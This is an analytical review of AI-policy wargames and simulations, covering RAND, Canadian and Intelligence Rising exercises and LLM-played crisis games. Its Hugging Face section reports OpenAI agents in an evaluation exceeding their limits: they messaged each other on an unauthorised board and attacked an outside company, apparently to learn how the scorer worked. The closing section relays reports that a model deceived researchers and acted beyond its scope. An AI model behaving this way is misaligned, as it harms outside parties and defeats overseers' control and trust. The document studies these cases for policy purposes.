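In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, so the government could no longer limit the attacks by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what kind of event they were facing. A threshold, such as a certain number of hospitals losing their computer systems in one day, is easy to write in advance. Recruiting independent experts who can test a model takes much longer, so a government that wants them in a crisis has to start earlier.

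Some scenarios concern economic and social disruption rather than attacks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines games from two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", played between April 2025 and May 2026. The players included former officials, business and civil society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could replace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. The government would then collect less income tax just as more people needed support. Players also feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight.

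They found no good answer to competition with China. Adopting AI faster might cause more unrest at home, while slowing down might reduce the United States' economic and political influence. RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and approving in advance emergency spending that would begin once job losses pass a set threshold. The system would have to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by an ordinary recession, or the spending rules would have to suit both.

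Businesses and civil society groups could do some of this work themselves. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five RAND tabletop exercises as well as interviews and earlier research. They suggest that AI developers document their safety case, that large customers and insurers demand evidence of good risk management, and that employers and unions plan for job losses. A hospital group could refuse to buy an AI that nobody outside its developer had tested, without waiting for a new law, but this would have little effect on a developer that earned its money elsewhere.

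### The Canadian exercise

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a full-day workshop on AI and national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Security and intelligence officials attended, along with AI researchers and people from industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five futures for 2030 that the participants considered:

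| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as today, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but below AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | At least two controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
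| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | At least one uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent anyone building one |

The organisers built their five scenarios from the rate of AI progress, how well people can control AI, and the number of leading developers. They described five possible rates of progress, which would give 30 combinations with only two levels of control and three patterns of competition. They chose the five scenarios to illustrate neglected risks.

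The Ottawa participants compared several rates of AI progress, whereas a RAND committee had to advise a president about an attack that had happened that morning. The Ottawa workshop was therefore closer to Convergence Analysis's scenario planning than to a crisis simulation, and it was less suited to showing how officials would behave with an hour to decide.

The suggested policies can conflict. A government that expects AI progress to stall should encourage people to use AI, while one that expects an uncontrollable superintelligence should try to stop anyone building it. In RAND's exercise the best response depends on who attacked, and in the Canadian one it depends on how fast AI is advancing and whether people can control it. Both exercises therefore give governments a reason to invest in learning which situation they face.

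Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main recommendation is to start preparing for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also record proposals to limit AI in important military decisions and to prevent a single leader or company from taking control of advanced AI. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text, they say, doesn't necessarily represent everyone's views. The recommendations shouldn't be read as the Canadian government's position or as the unanimous advice of the 30 people in the room.

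### Robot Insurgency and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give a timeline of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

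METR investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Uncontrolled AI agents whose owner is unknown | OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation |
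| Time to identify them | One week between the two briefings | Nine days from the start of the attack |
| Damage | 26 deaths and disrupted infrastructure, followed by seized factories | A break-in at a company |
| Motive | Unknown | Mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, in METR's judgement |
| Who contains the agents | Governments, if anyone can | OpenAI |

Smith and colleagues wrote about AI agents carrying out an attack that no person had ordered, nearly nine months before it happened. They also anticipated a delay before anyone knew who was responsible. An official advising the President on 17 July would have known about the attack but not that it came from OpenAI's test, much like players in the first turn of the exercise. Players in Robot Insurgency had predicted that the government would depend on private companies for information about an AI's behaviour, and in July it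 was OpenAI that traced the agents.

The scenario's designers deserve the credit for anticipating rogue agents. Players in all four runs learned about the agents from the briefing, so their agreement that an AI was responsible isn't evidence that the games could predict rogue agents. RAND also chose a severe version of the threat to see what a government would need. The breach confirms that agents can attack an outside company without being instructed to, but not that they could take over factories around the world.

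Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* treats the OpenAI case as an example of how unpredictable automated hacking can be, and argues that AI may use heavy-handed tactics that are easy to detect. If so, defenders have a better chance of stopping an attack early than the players had in Robot Insurgency, where the agents spread worldwide within a week. However, more capable agents might be harder to detect, so one clumsy attack is weak evidence that later attacks will be easy to catch.

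The agents in the July breach came from an American company's own test, and the scenario left out this most ordinary part of the event. The players debated war with China and electromagnetic weapons, but the urgent questions in July were whether OpenAI could stop its agents and whether outsiders could check its account of what happened. In the scenario, no one had identified a developer who could be told to switch the agents off. The players also didn't have to consider hundreds of agents recruiting one another through a message board, in which case switching off a single agent would achieve little.

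The European exercise comes closer to the government's situation, because its players had to deal with a company that they relied on for information and had reasons not to confront. In the exercise, however, criminals were misusing the company's model, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Shamir and colleagues published their findings ten days before that attack began.

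RAND could build a new exercise from the real sequence of events. The first briefing would contain only what Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. In the second, OpenAI would report that the agents were its own and it had contained them. The committee would then have to decide whether to believe this, what records it could require the company to hand over, and whether the company's other tests should continue in the meantime.

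## Who takes part, and how do the players shape the outcome?

Whether that committee believed OpenAI would depend partly on who sat on it. A former intelligence officer might assume the company was hiding something, while an engineer might ask for the logs. Players make the decisions within the limits of a game's rules, so a reader needs to know who they were.

### Who sits at the table

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games of Intelligence Rising in four years. Groups were usually small, and in 39 of the games (91 per cent) at least some players had expert knowledge or were training to acquire it. A game with one AI researcher and seven novices counts the same as one with eight specialists, so the percentage doesn't measure how much expertise informed a particular decision, such as breaking a treaty.

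RAND's reports often give the number of players. In Robot Insurgency, one group consisted entirely of officials and another included only one official. If the first group had asked for military options and the second for more evidence, a reader couldn't tell whether government experience explained the difference. The European exercises probably matched people to roles most closely, since some of the officials who played Cabinet members presumably brief actual Cabinet members.

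The AI Futures Project's sessions have had roughly 240 to 420 seats in total, judging by their number and size, and some people played more than once. The detailed accounts come from individual players such as Adler, and people who write about AI for a newsletter are probably not typical players.

Bigger games leave more room for newcomers. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer new to AI safety, describes an early preview of The Endgame, D. Scott Phoenix's live role-play for about 40 players. The preview took place in Berkeley, where many people who work on AI safety live, so even 40 players might have held similar views about AI.

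Chinese officials, elected politicians and the heads of AI companies rarely take part in these games. Members of Congress did play in the CSIS exercise, but an AI played Beijing. Experts can study the interests of the people they stand in for, but they don't know everything that would affect those people's decisions. For example, a chief executive knows which investors would revolt if she delayed a model, and a senator knows which colleagues owe him a vote. Players also don't risk their own jobs or shares when they give up the lead in AI, as the real decision-makers would.

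### Playing a stranger

Western players often have to portray Chinese leaders, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider one of the game's problems. A player who knows little about Chinese politics may act as an American would in the same position, or as American journalists expect Beijing to act, and the other teams then respond to a Western idea of China.

Suppose Western players represent China in ten games and reject foreign inspectors in eight. The result may show only that Westerners expect China to refuse. If former Chinese diplomats then took the role and refused in only three of ten games, the difference would suggest that the first result partly reflected who was playing. In the "Optimal China" session of the AI Futures exercise, some of China's weakness may likewise have come from the person playing it.

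American players also have trouble playing their own country. When the presidency changes party during a game, the same person has to play a new president with different allies and promises. A player who has spent two turns building an AI regulator as a Democrat may keep protecting it as a Republican because she built it. The organisers could give the role to someone else, but the new player wouldn't have followed the negotiations.

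Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that safety-minded participants tended to champion AI safety whatever role they had. A group of such players will probably agree to slow down AI development more readily than real governments and companies would. If they race anyway, that is stronger evidence that real actors would race than if the players had never worried about AI.

The bias can also run the other way. Someone who thinks that technology executives are reckless may play one as more reckless than the real person is. Organisers could check for bias by asking players beforehand how dangerous they think AI is and what they expect their character to do, then comparing the answers with their moves.

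### Animal advocates and AGI

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play through the arrival of AGI. The organisers had adapted the AI 2027 exercise, which they had already run once unchanged and once with a scenario about animal welfare. The Warsaw game had four rounds over three hours. The organisers matched roles to the players' expertise, and the roles covered governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocacy groups, funders and the media.

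The story began in January 2029 under a Vance administration. China was promoting Golden Wing, a system that used AI to raise caged chickens, both at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American laboratories had built AGI. Most of the advocates' usual methods failed:

| What the advocates tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mass campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions | Consumers barely responded, because the chicken was cheap and easy to get |
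| An undercover investigation in China | It failed |
| A strike by vegan employees of a large AI company | It worked briefly, but AGI then made the strikers replaceable, and the US government ordered their dismissal |
| Agreeing on welfare measures with the meat industry | The work stalled, because no law or retailer required anyone to use them |

In the first round of the game, the American president banned cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. Governments elsewhere feared war and funded alternative proteins to secure their food supply. This probably helped animals more than animal advocates' campaigns did, though that was not the governments' aim. Sympathetic employees of AI companies became extremely rich and gave the animal movement hundreds of millions of dollars. But major funders stopped supporting animal rights groups, and some organisations lost their charitable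 tax status. An alliance that welfare and rights groups had formed early on then became essential. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president.

A group of AI policy experts would probably have paid more attention to chips and treaties, and less to food prices or charity law. The failed strike still matters for AI policy. Many people hope that employees will restrain AI companies, as the 1,000 who signed the petition after Plan A tried to do. Employees have that influence because the companies need their work, so if AGI can do the work, employees may have to use their influence before it arrives.

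The game ended with the United States and China close to a world war, as did the previous animal-welfare version. This is hardly independent support for the AI 2027 team's results, since the organisers borrowed that team's exercise. The campaigns also had little time to succeed. One participant thought the animal organisations were badly underprepared and hadn't worked out a strategy beforehand, so the game mostly tested plans people improvised that afternoon.

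One of the main things the organisers noticed in Warsaw was that governments ignored animals during a crisis. For future games, they suggested making players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. This would give advocates more practice, but the organisers could no longer observe whether governments ignore animals in a crisis when players choose their own actions.

### Snow Globe

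A language model can take a seat that no suitable person is available to fill. Snow Globe, an open-source program, can fill every seat in a game, including the facilitator's. It comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe how a round works:

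1. A "control" agent, which acts as facilitator, gives each player agent the history of the game so far. If the game has secrets, each player can get a different, incomplete history.
2. Each player agent also has a written persona, such as a lawyer or a head of state. It states in its own words what it would do.
3. If several agents form a team, a designated leader combines their answers.
4. The control agent turns all the plans into a story of what happens over the next month or year, and this becomes part of the history.

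Real crises often include important events that no leader ordered, such as riots. The designers add a short instruction to include unexpected consequences so that the program produces such events. People can take any role through a web page, so an official could face a simulated opponent or consult a staff of simulated advisers. Without human players, the program finishes a small tabletop exercise in less than a minute and can repeat the same game many times with different results.

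Hogan and Brennen used such repeats to test whether personas matter. The leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, each made one move in a dispute over a province. Each leader was either a "dove", told to avoid war no matter what, or a "hawk", told to put its country's claims first even if that meant starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be luck, but the rise to 14 is too large to be luck.

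The hawks' instructions already mentioned starting a war, so the result mainly shows that the program follows instructions. A useful simulation of a Chinese leader would also need to respond believably to situations that nobody had anticipated when writing the persona.

A model's own tendencies can also override its persona. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's use in a joint project with the CIA. In early tests, the small model Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did this less. An organiser who saw only Mistral 7B's results might conclude that the crisis was easy to settle.

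In the project's first full game, in April 2025, the models advised people instead of replacing them. Six players each chose AI assistants with temperaments such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Tactician, all running on GPT-4o. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Fewer than six players must have answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. The survey didn't establish whether the new ideas were any good.

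### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models decide as people do by giving both the same crisis. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated their own teams of six, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. All three models are now old, so the results are best read as a record of what early models did.

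The teams advised the US President about a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in 2026. An American carrier group faced many Chinese militia boats, and the teams had to decide how the Navy could use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Every team faced this same second move regardless of what it had recommended, which made the teams easier to compare. The experimenters also randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. Only China's attitude detectably affected the experts' choices.

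Over the two moves, players could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models did not match the experts more closely on this measure. All the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at the Chinese boats.

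The models were somewhat more likely than the expert teams to become aggressive after a cautious start. Of the expert teams that took de-escalatory actions in the first move, 65 per cent took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the experts' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 78 per cent, so the gap with GPT-4 may be due to chance.

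The models were much worse at imitating the people on a team. Their simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling them to discuss the problem until they reached agreement didn't help. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team chose.

That seems to contradict the result with doves and hawks, possibly because Hogan and Brennen gave each leader a goal, whereas Lamparth and colleagues described the players' characters and left the President's orders unchanged. A model may follow an explicit goal and ignore a personality. If so, an organiser can't get a convincing Chinese president simply by writing that he is proud and suspicious. The organiser would have to specify what he wants and what he would risk for it.

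### A Russia that was too reasonable

In November 2025, 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played a wargame against an AI-run Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game in a report for the National Security Institute at George Mason University. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with a naval escort. The players had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority, and ChatGPT then decided what Russia did. A person checked ChatGPT's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

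The institute used what Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0, without special training. Its instructions gave Russian institutions different weights, with the highest for Putin's regime, and penalized escalation. The penalty was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

The simulated Russia was a capable opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. Some attachés then wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument. A scripted second briefing can't respond to players' moves in this way, so an AI opponent could improve exercises such as RAND's.

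The attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged how realistically the AI played. They recognised its use of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations, but found it too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another leader privately or retaliated out of proportion. It also seemed to increase the pressure step by step whatever NATO did.

Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions, which rewarded caution and left out humiliation and Putin's personality. The game therefore can't show that either an AI or Russia would be a cautious adversary. Practising only against this version could be dangerous for NATO, because officers might learn to expect an opponent who always stops short of war.

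The AI also made factual mistakes. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but an organiser still needs someone present who can catch them.

### Nuclear crises without people

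Early studies found that models can look incautious with a different set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such study, in which models chose from 27 actions during a simulated 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first, and none de-escalated during the crisis.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with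 a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action had changed.

At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level or went beyond it:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
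| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

A threat of strategic strikes ranks above tactical use, so a model that went straight to the threat would count in the first column without having fired anything. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme, while Gemini's only one was deliberate.

GPT-5.2 changed most when the game had a deadline. It lost every open-ended game and typically escalated no further than nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level every time and won 75 per cent of them. Its opponents had often predicted from its earlier restraint that it would back down again. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so they may not explain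 the whole change.

In 21 games, the models never used any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. Even when they reduced the violence, they didn't offer the other side anything. A facilitator who used such models to test an AI treaty might find that every negotiation failed, and wrongly conclude that governments would refuse to compromise too.

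However, every game produced a winner, and a side that was losing at the deadline had nothing to gain from restraint. Human experts might also escalate under those rules. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. The next step would be to give teams of experts the same scenarios, options and deadlines, as Lamparth and colleagues did for the Taiwan Strait.

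Even a single model may not give stable answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which researchers changed models' decisions by rewording the prompt or running it again. In another study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An organiser who uses a language model to play a Chinese leader should therefore run the game in Chinese as well, and treat a large difference in the results as a reason to doubt both versions.

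### One person and a cast of models

The AI Futures Project wants to put its exercise online and eventually have millions of people play it. According to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, language models could play the other characters. One person could then play the US President, for example, without a facilitator or a dozen colleagues. The game could also reach people who would never be invited to a session in Washington or Berkeley.

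The designers of Intelligence Rising told Axios that they learn more from the board game than from their online version, even though people also negotiate with each other online. If language models played the roles instead, the choice of model would influence the outcome of every game. Players would learn that nobody ever makes concessions if the simulated China behaved like the models in Payne's tournament, but that a friendly proposal is usually enough if it behaved like Mistral 7B. Running more games with the same model would repeat its habits, and an update to the model could suddenly change what players learn.

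The project could limit this by having several models play China and publishing how often each one accepts the same treaty. It could also compare the models' decisions with those of people who have played China in the live sessions, though most of those people were probably not Chinese either.

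## Why do players keep racing and put safety off?

Most games of Intelligence Rising became a race, even though the players had varied backgrounds and many already worried about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns that recurred across the 43 games, and most fit into one causal chain. Companies compete for the means to build AI, put off safety work because it slows them down, and draw their governments into the contest. The side that falls behind steals from the leader, and sometimes attacks before the leader can deploy RTAI.

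Some of these steps may come from the rules more than from the players' judgement. A step that players would not take under different rules is weaker evidence of how real governments and companies would act.

### Competition for researchers and chips

Every team tries to gather whatever speeds up research. In these 43 games, the talent score covered data and computing power as well as researchers. Alphabet's players might open laboratories in Europe and Africa, while Tencent's might fund scholarships and recruit through the company's popular video games. The US government might give AI researchers more visas, and China might invest in chip factories. A small lead in research tends to grow, so rivals feel they must respond at once.

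In the games, the companies almost always raced when all research was public. Each could see how close the others were and build on their results. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would also make research public, but under a limit on capabilities that both countries enforce. The games suggest that openness without such a limit could speed up the race.

The victory conditions encourage hoarding, since a large enough lead in budget or power wins the game outright. Without them, some players might settle for a comfortable profit. But players would probably still compete, because real companies bid for researchers and chips without any victory conditions.

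### Who pays for safety?

Companies spent much of the negotiations telling their own government and its rival how much AI safety mattered. But they put most of their talent into basic research to unlock the next level sooner, and turned to the missing safety technologies only when RTAI was within reach. Some tried to persuade governments to pay for the safety work, or other companies to share it, so that they wouldn't bear the cost alone.

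Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this hypocritical, but the research dice allow a more sympathetic explanation. A company with five units of talent has an 87 per cent chance of a breakthrough that needs one success. If it moves two units to safety, its chance falls to 70 per cent. Only that company's chance falls, but every team benefits from the safety work because an unsafe RTAI makes everyone lose. A sincere company could therefore want more safety work and still refuse to be the only one doing it. Governments could have found out which companies were sincere by proposing a rule that all of them move the same share of talent to safety, but they rarely prioritised even audits of the laboratories.

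The final safety check comes only when a team builds RTAI, so a company loses little by neglecting safety at the earlier levels. If companies could lose customers over an unsafe level 3 product, they would probably do some of the postponed work sooner. They would still face a trade-off, because a researcher who works on safety isn't working on capabilities.

Postponing safety work also makes it harder for teams to cooperate at the last minute, because they reach the final stage with very different levels of safety knowledge. Some keep their safety research private because publishing it would reveal how their most capable systems work. Others can read published research but have no time to adapt it to a system it wasn't meant for.

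### Two blocs

In most games, governments joined the race through their companies, by funding them, buying their services or partnering with them. In a large minority, the two states raced directly, which often required nationalising a company or coming close to it.

The players representing China and Tencent often spent most of a turn planning together at the same table, though the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American government players had to win their companies over, often by promising favourable regulation. Even then, American companies acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones did. Some refused to develop autonomous weapons, while others agreed in return for resources and often did the work in secret. Late in the game, a partnership between the US government and a company often let the company decide when to deploy RTAI while the American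 military protected it.

The list of teams almost settles these blocs in advance, because it has one or two companies on each side and no government in between. Facilitators also made American players pass extra dice checks before they could nationalise a company, to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The finding that China directs its companies more easily therefore comes partly from the rules. Organisers could test how much of the pattern remains by adding a European government that companies from both countries want to sell to. Even without these rules, each state would have some power over the companies on its territory.

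Players still raced when the American and Chinese governments stayed mostly uninvolved. American companies then tended to get ahead and often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with violence. This was more common when the race had narrowed to two American companies.

### Theft

Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. Teams mostly hacked their rivals, but states also bribed employees of foreign companies. A team that never spent an action on security could discover in the last turn that a rival had stolen everything it had built.

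Late in the game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in cyber power, so the most advanced research was valuable and hard to protect. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power to defend it, but they could still lose the dice roll. A successful theft in the final turn removed the lead that everyone had been planning around, and players had no time left to negotiate over the change.

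Secret moves make theft easy in the game, and players can use a stolen technology immediately. A real thief would also need enough chips to run the model and people who understood it. Theft would probably remain common in the game even if all moves were public, because it takes far fewer resources than doing the research.

Secrecy may matter more for how governments react. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that building up cyber power was often more destabilising than building up hard power. They suggest this is because armies grow in public, while teams can build up cyber power in private. Players also seemed to think hacking broke fewer norms than military force, so they may have used cyber power more readily for that reason instead. Organisers could separate the two explanations by making cyber scores public in half the games and private in the rest.

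### Several teams build RTAI at once

Publication and theft helped trailing teams catch up, and more than one team often reached RTAI in the final turn. Typically, one company published a breakthrough, or the facilitator announced that someone else had made it independently, and several companies then put their talent into the last step. Each team that deployed rolled separately for safety, and if any system was unsafe, the story ended badly.

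Suppose each system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others, and a good ending requires all of them to be safe. The chance of a good ending is then 60 per cent with one system, 36 per cent with two, and 22 per cent with three. A second company therefore adds a lot of danger even if it is as careful as the first.

The length of a turn creates some of these ties. If one company would have finished in March of the first year and another in November of the second, the game treats them as simultaneous. With shorter turns, many ties would become leads, and the first company could then decide how to respond to the second. Ties would also be rarer if facilitators stopped announcing independent breakthroughs, but some would remain because real companies also learn from one another's published work and hire one another's staff.

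### Attacks by the side that is behind

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from achieving RTAI. For example, China and Tencent learn from Alphabet's publications, or by spying, that Alphabet is close to RTAI. They launch a joint cyberattack to halt the project or, if possible, take the technology. Other games ended in conventional war, and a few involved nuclear weapons.

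Players attacked because they expected RTAI to give its owner a decisive advantage. A state with no guarantee of its future independence could see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence. Good safety work by the leader did not remove that fear, since even a perfectly safe American system would still be under American control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw strong safety efforts fail because the side that was behind started a conflict to keep its rival's values from dominating the world permanently.

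They report that military conflict never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, reduced the number of researchers, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy in a hurry. Fighting over chips had more limited effects. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly for computing power, and its forces seized the chipmaker TSMC's factories. This set Western companies back considerably and sometimes helped China, if it could restart production. AI progress slowed but did not stop, and the two states trusted each other less afterwards.

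Such attacks carry less risk when the game has a fixed end, because nobody has to govern a ruined country after the last turn and a team that is about to lose has nothing left to protect. If play continued for another ten years, some players would probably hold back. Others might still attack, because their fear of a rival's decisive advantage doesn't depend on when the session ends. RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise had no winners, and many of its players still recommended sabotage, though its scenario encouraged escalation.

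### The choice to wait

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy RTAI whether it wanted to delay. No team chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns. This is striking, particularly because many of the players already knew about AI safety and had spent the afternoon discussing it. Whether there were enough games to generalize from this result is a separate question.

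Suppose a company's AI has a 40 per cent chance of being safe if the company deploys it now, and a 60 per cent chance if it waits one turn. During that turn, a rival may deploy first with probability *q*, and the rival's AI would have a 40 per cent chance of being safe. The company values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at *v*. Deploying now is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.4*qv*, so waiting makes sense when the second value is higher.

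| Value of a rival's safe AI (*v*) | The company should wait if a rival's chance of going first (*q*) is |
|---|---|
| 0, no better than a disaster | below 33 per cent |
| 0.5 | below 50 per cent |
| 1, as good as the company's own | anything below 100 per cent |

The victory conditions set *v* at 0 because they give a team no credit when a rival wins. In the last turn, a player who only wants to win gains nothing by waiting, since there will be no second chance to deploy. Players who stayed in character should have put *v* higher, because their characters would rather live under a rival's safe AI than die. Nobody delayed, which suggests that they played to win, believed a rival was very close, or just wanted to see the final roll after four hours at the table.

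Facilitators could find out why teams refuse to wait by asking them in the debrief, or by adding two turns to the game without saying in advance when it would end. If teams still refused to wait, the fixed end could no longer explain it. Facilitators could then remove the victory conditions too. If teams refused even then, the reason would have to be fear of their rivals or confidence in their own AI.

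The result applies to teams that were ready to deploy the final technology. In some games, players agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had built AGI or Comprehensive AI Services. A pause seems easier to accept when no team is one roll away from winning.

### Agreements and the secret question

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow RTAI down or develop it jointly. Races often led to negotiations near the end, but players had little time left and usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. The rushed agreements they did reach often collapsed.

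Under an optional rule called the defection check, the facilitator secretly asks each party that has signed a treaty whether it will comply or try to defect. The facilitator also tells them how easy defection would be, which depends on how much effort the parties put into verification. Usually at least one party defects, and it tends to be one with a lot of research capacity.

A treaty with many parties is fragile even if each is fairly reliable. If four teams each independently have an 80 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only 41 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it rises to 81 per cent. So a verification system can be useful without making cheating impossible.

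The check may increase defection by suggesting it to players and making it easy. A team that had to think of cheating itself, and use its own research to do it, might never cheat. However, the rules already allow secret research, and in one example Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the most capable AI before the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. Removing the check would therefore leave players with both a motive and a means to defect. If the check were removed and all research were public, a defector would have to break the treaty openly, and some players who cheat in secret would probably comply.

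### What the better endings shared

Games went better when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns, and included strict verification in their treaties. The two states also needed to assure each other that whoever built RTAI first would respect the other's autonomy. Pausing before the final stage often prevented a catastrophe, because it gave researchers time to check that the AI was safe.

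The rules partly guarantee that verification helps, because facilitators make defection harder for parties that invest in it. The effects of the other features are hard to separate from those of the players, since a cooperative group tends to build trust, share safety research and agree to a pause. A good ending therefore doesn't show which of these made the difference. Having a team argue for safety was clearly not enough, because at least one did so in almost every game. Even when everyone obeyed a treaty, the game usually ended with a dice roll to decide whether the AI was safe.

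The assurance of autonomy weakens the motive for the attacks by raising *v*, the value of a rival's safe AI in the calculation above. If China expects to keep its own government after an American success, it has less reason to strike first or rush its own system. After years of running the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who live in Britain and the United States and hold Western values, had become more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protected Western states. They consider such a victory far better than a global catastrophe.

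The winner could break its promise once nobody was strong enough to object. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that developers would have to build the guarantee into the AI itself and that the other side would have to inspect the work, which would mean cooperating on each country's most sensitive technology. The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If China won and didn't let Western states build their own RTAI, those states might have to use a Chinese system that followed Chinese censorship rules. A promise to respect each state's independence also doesn't settle the status of Taiwan.

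In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher said that governments sometimes still prioritized safety when they treated it as part of national security. An official with no interest in a global treaty may still want to know whether an American laboratory can keep its models from escaping.

### OpenAI holds back a model

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays press reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

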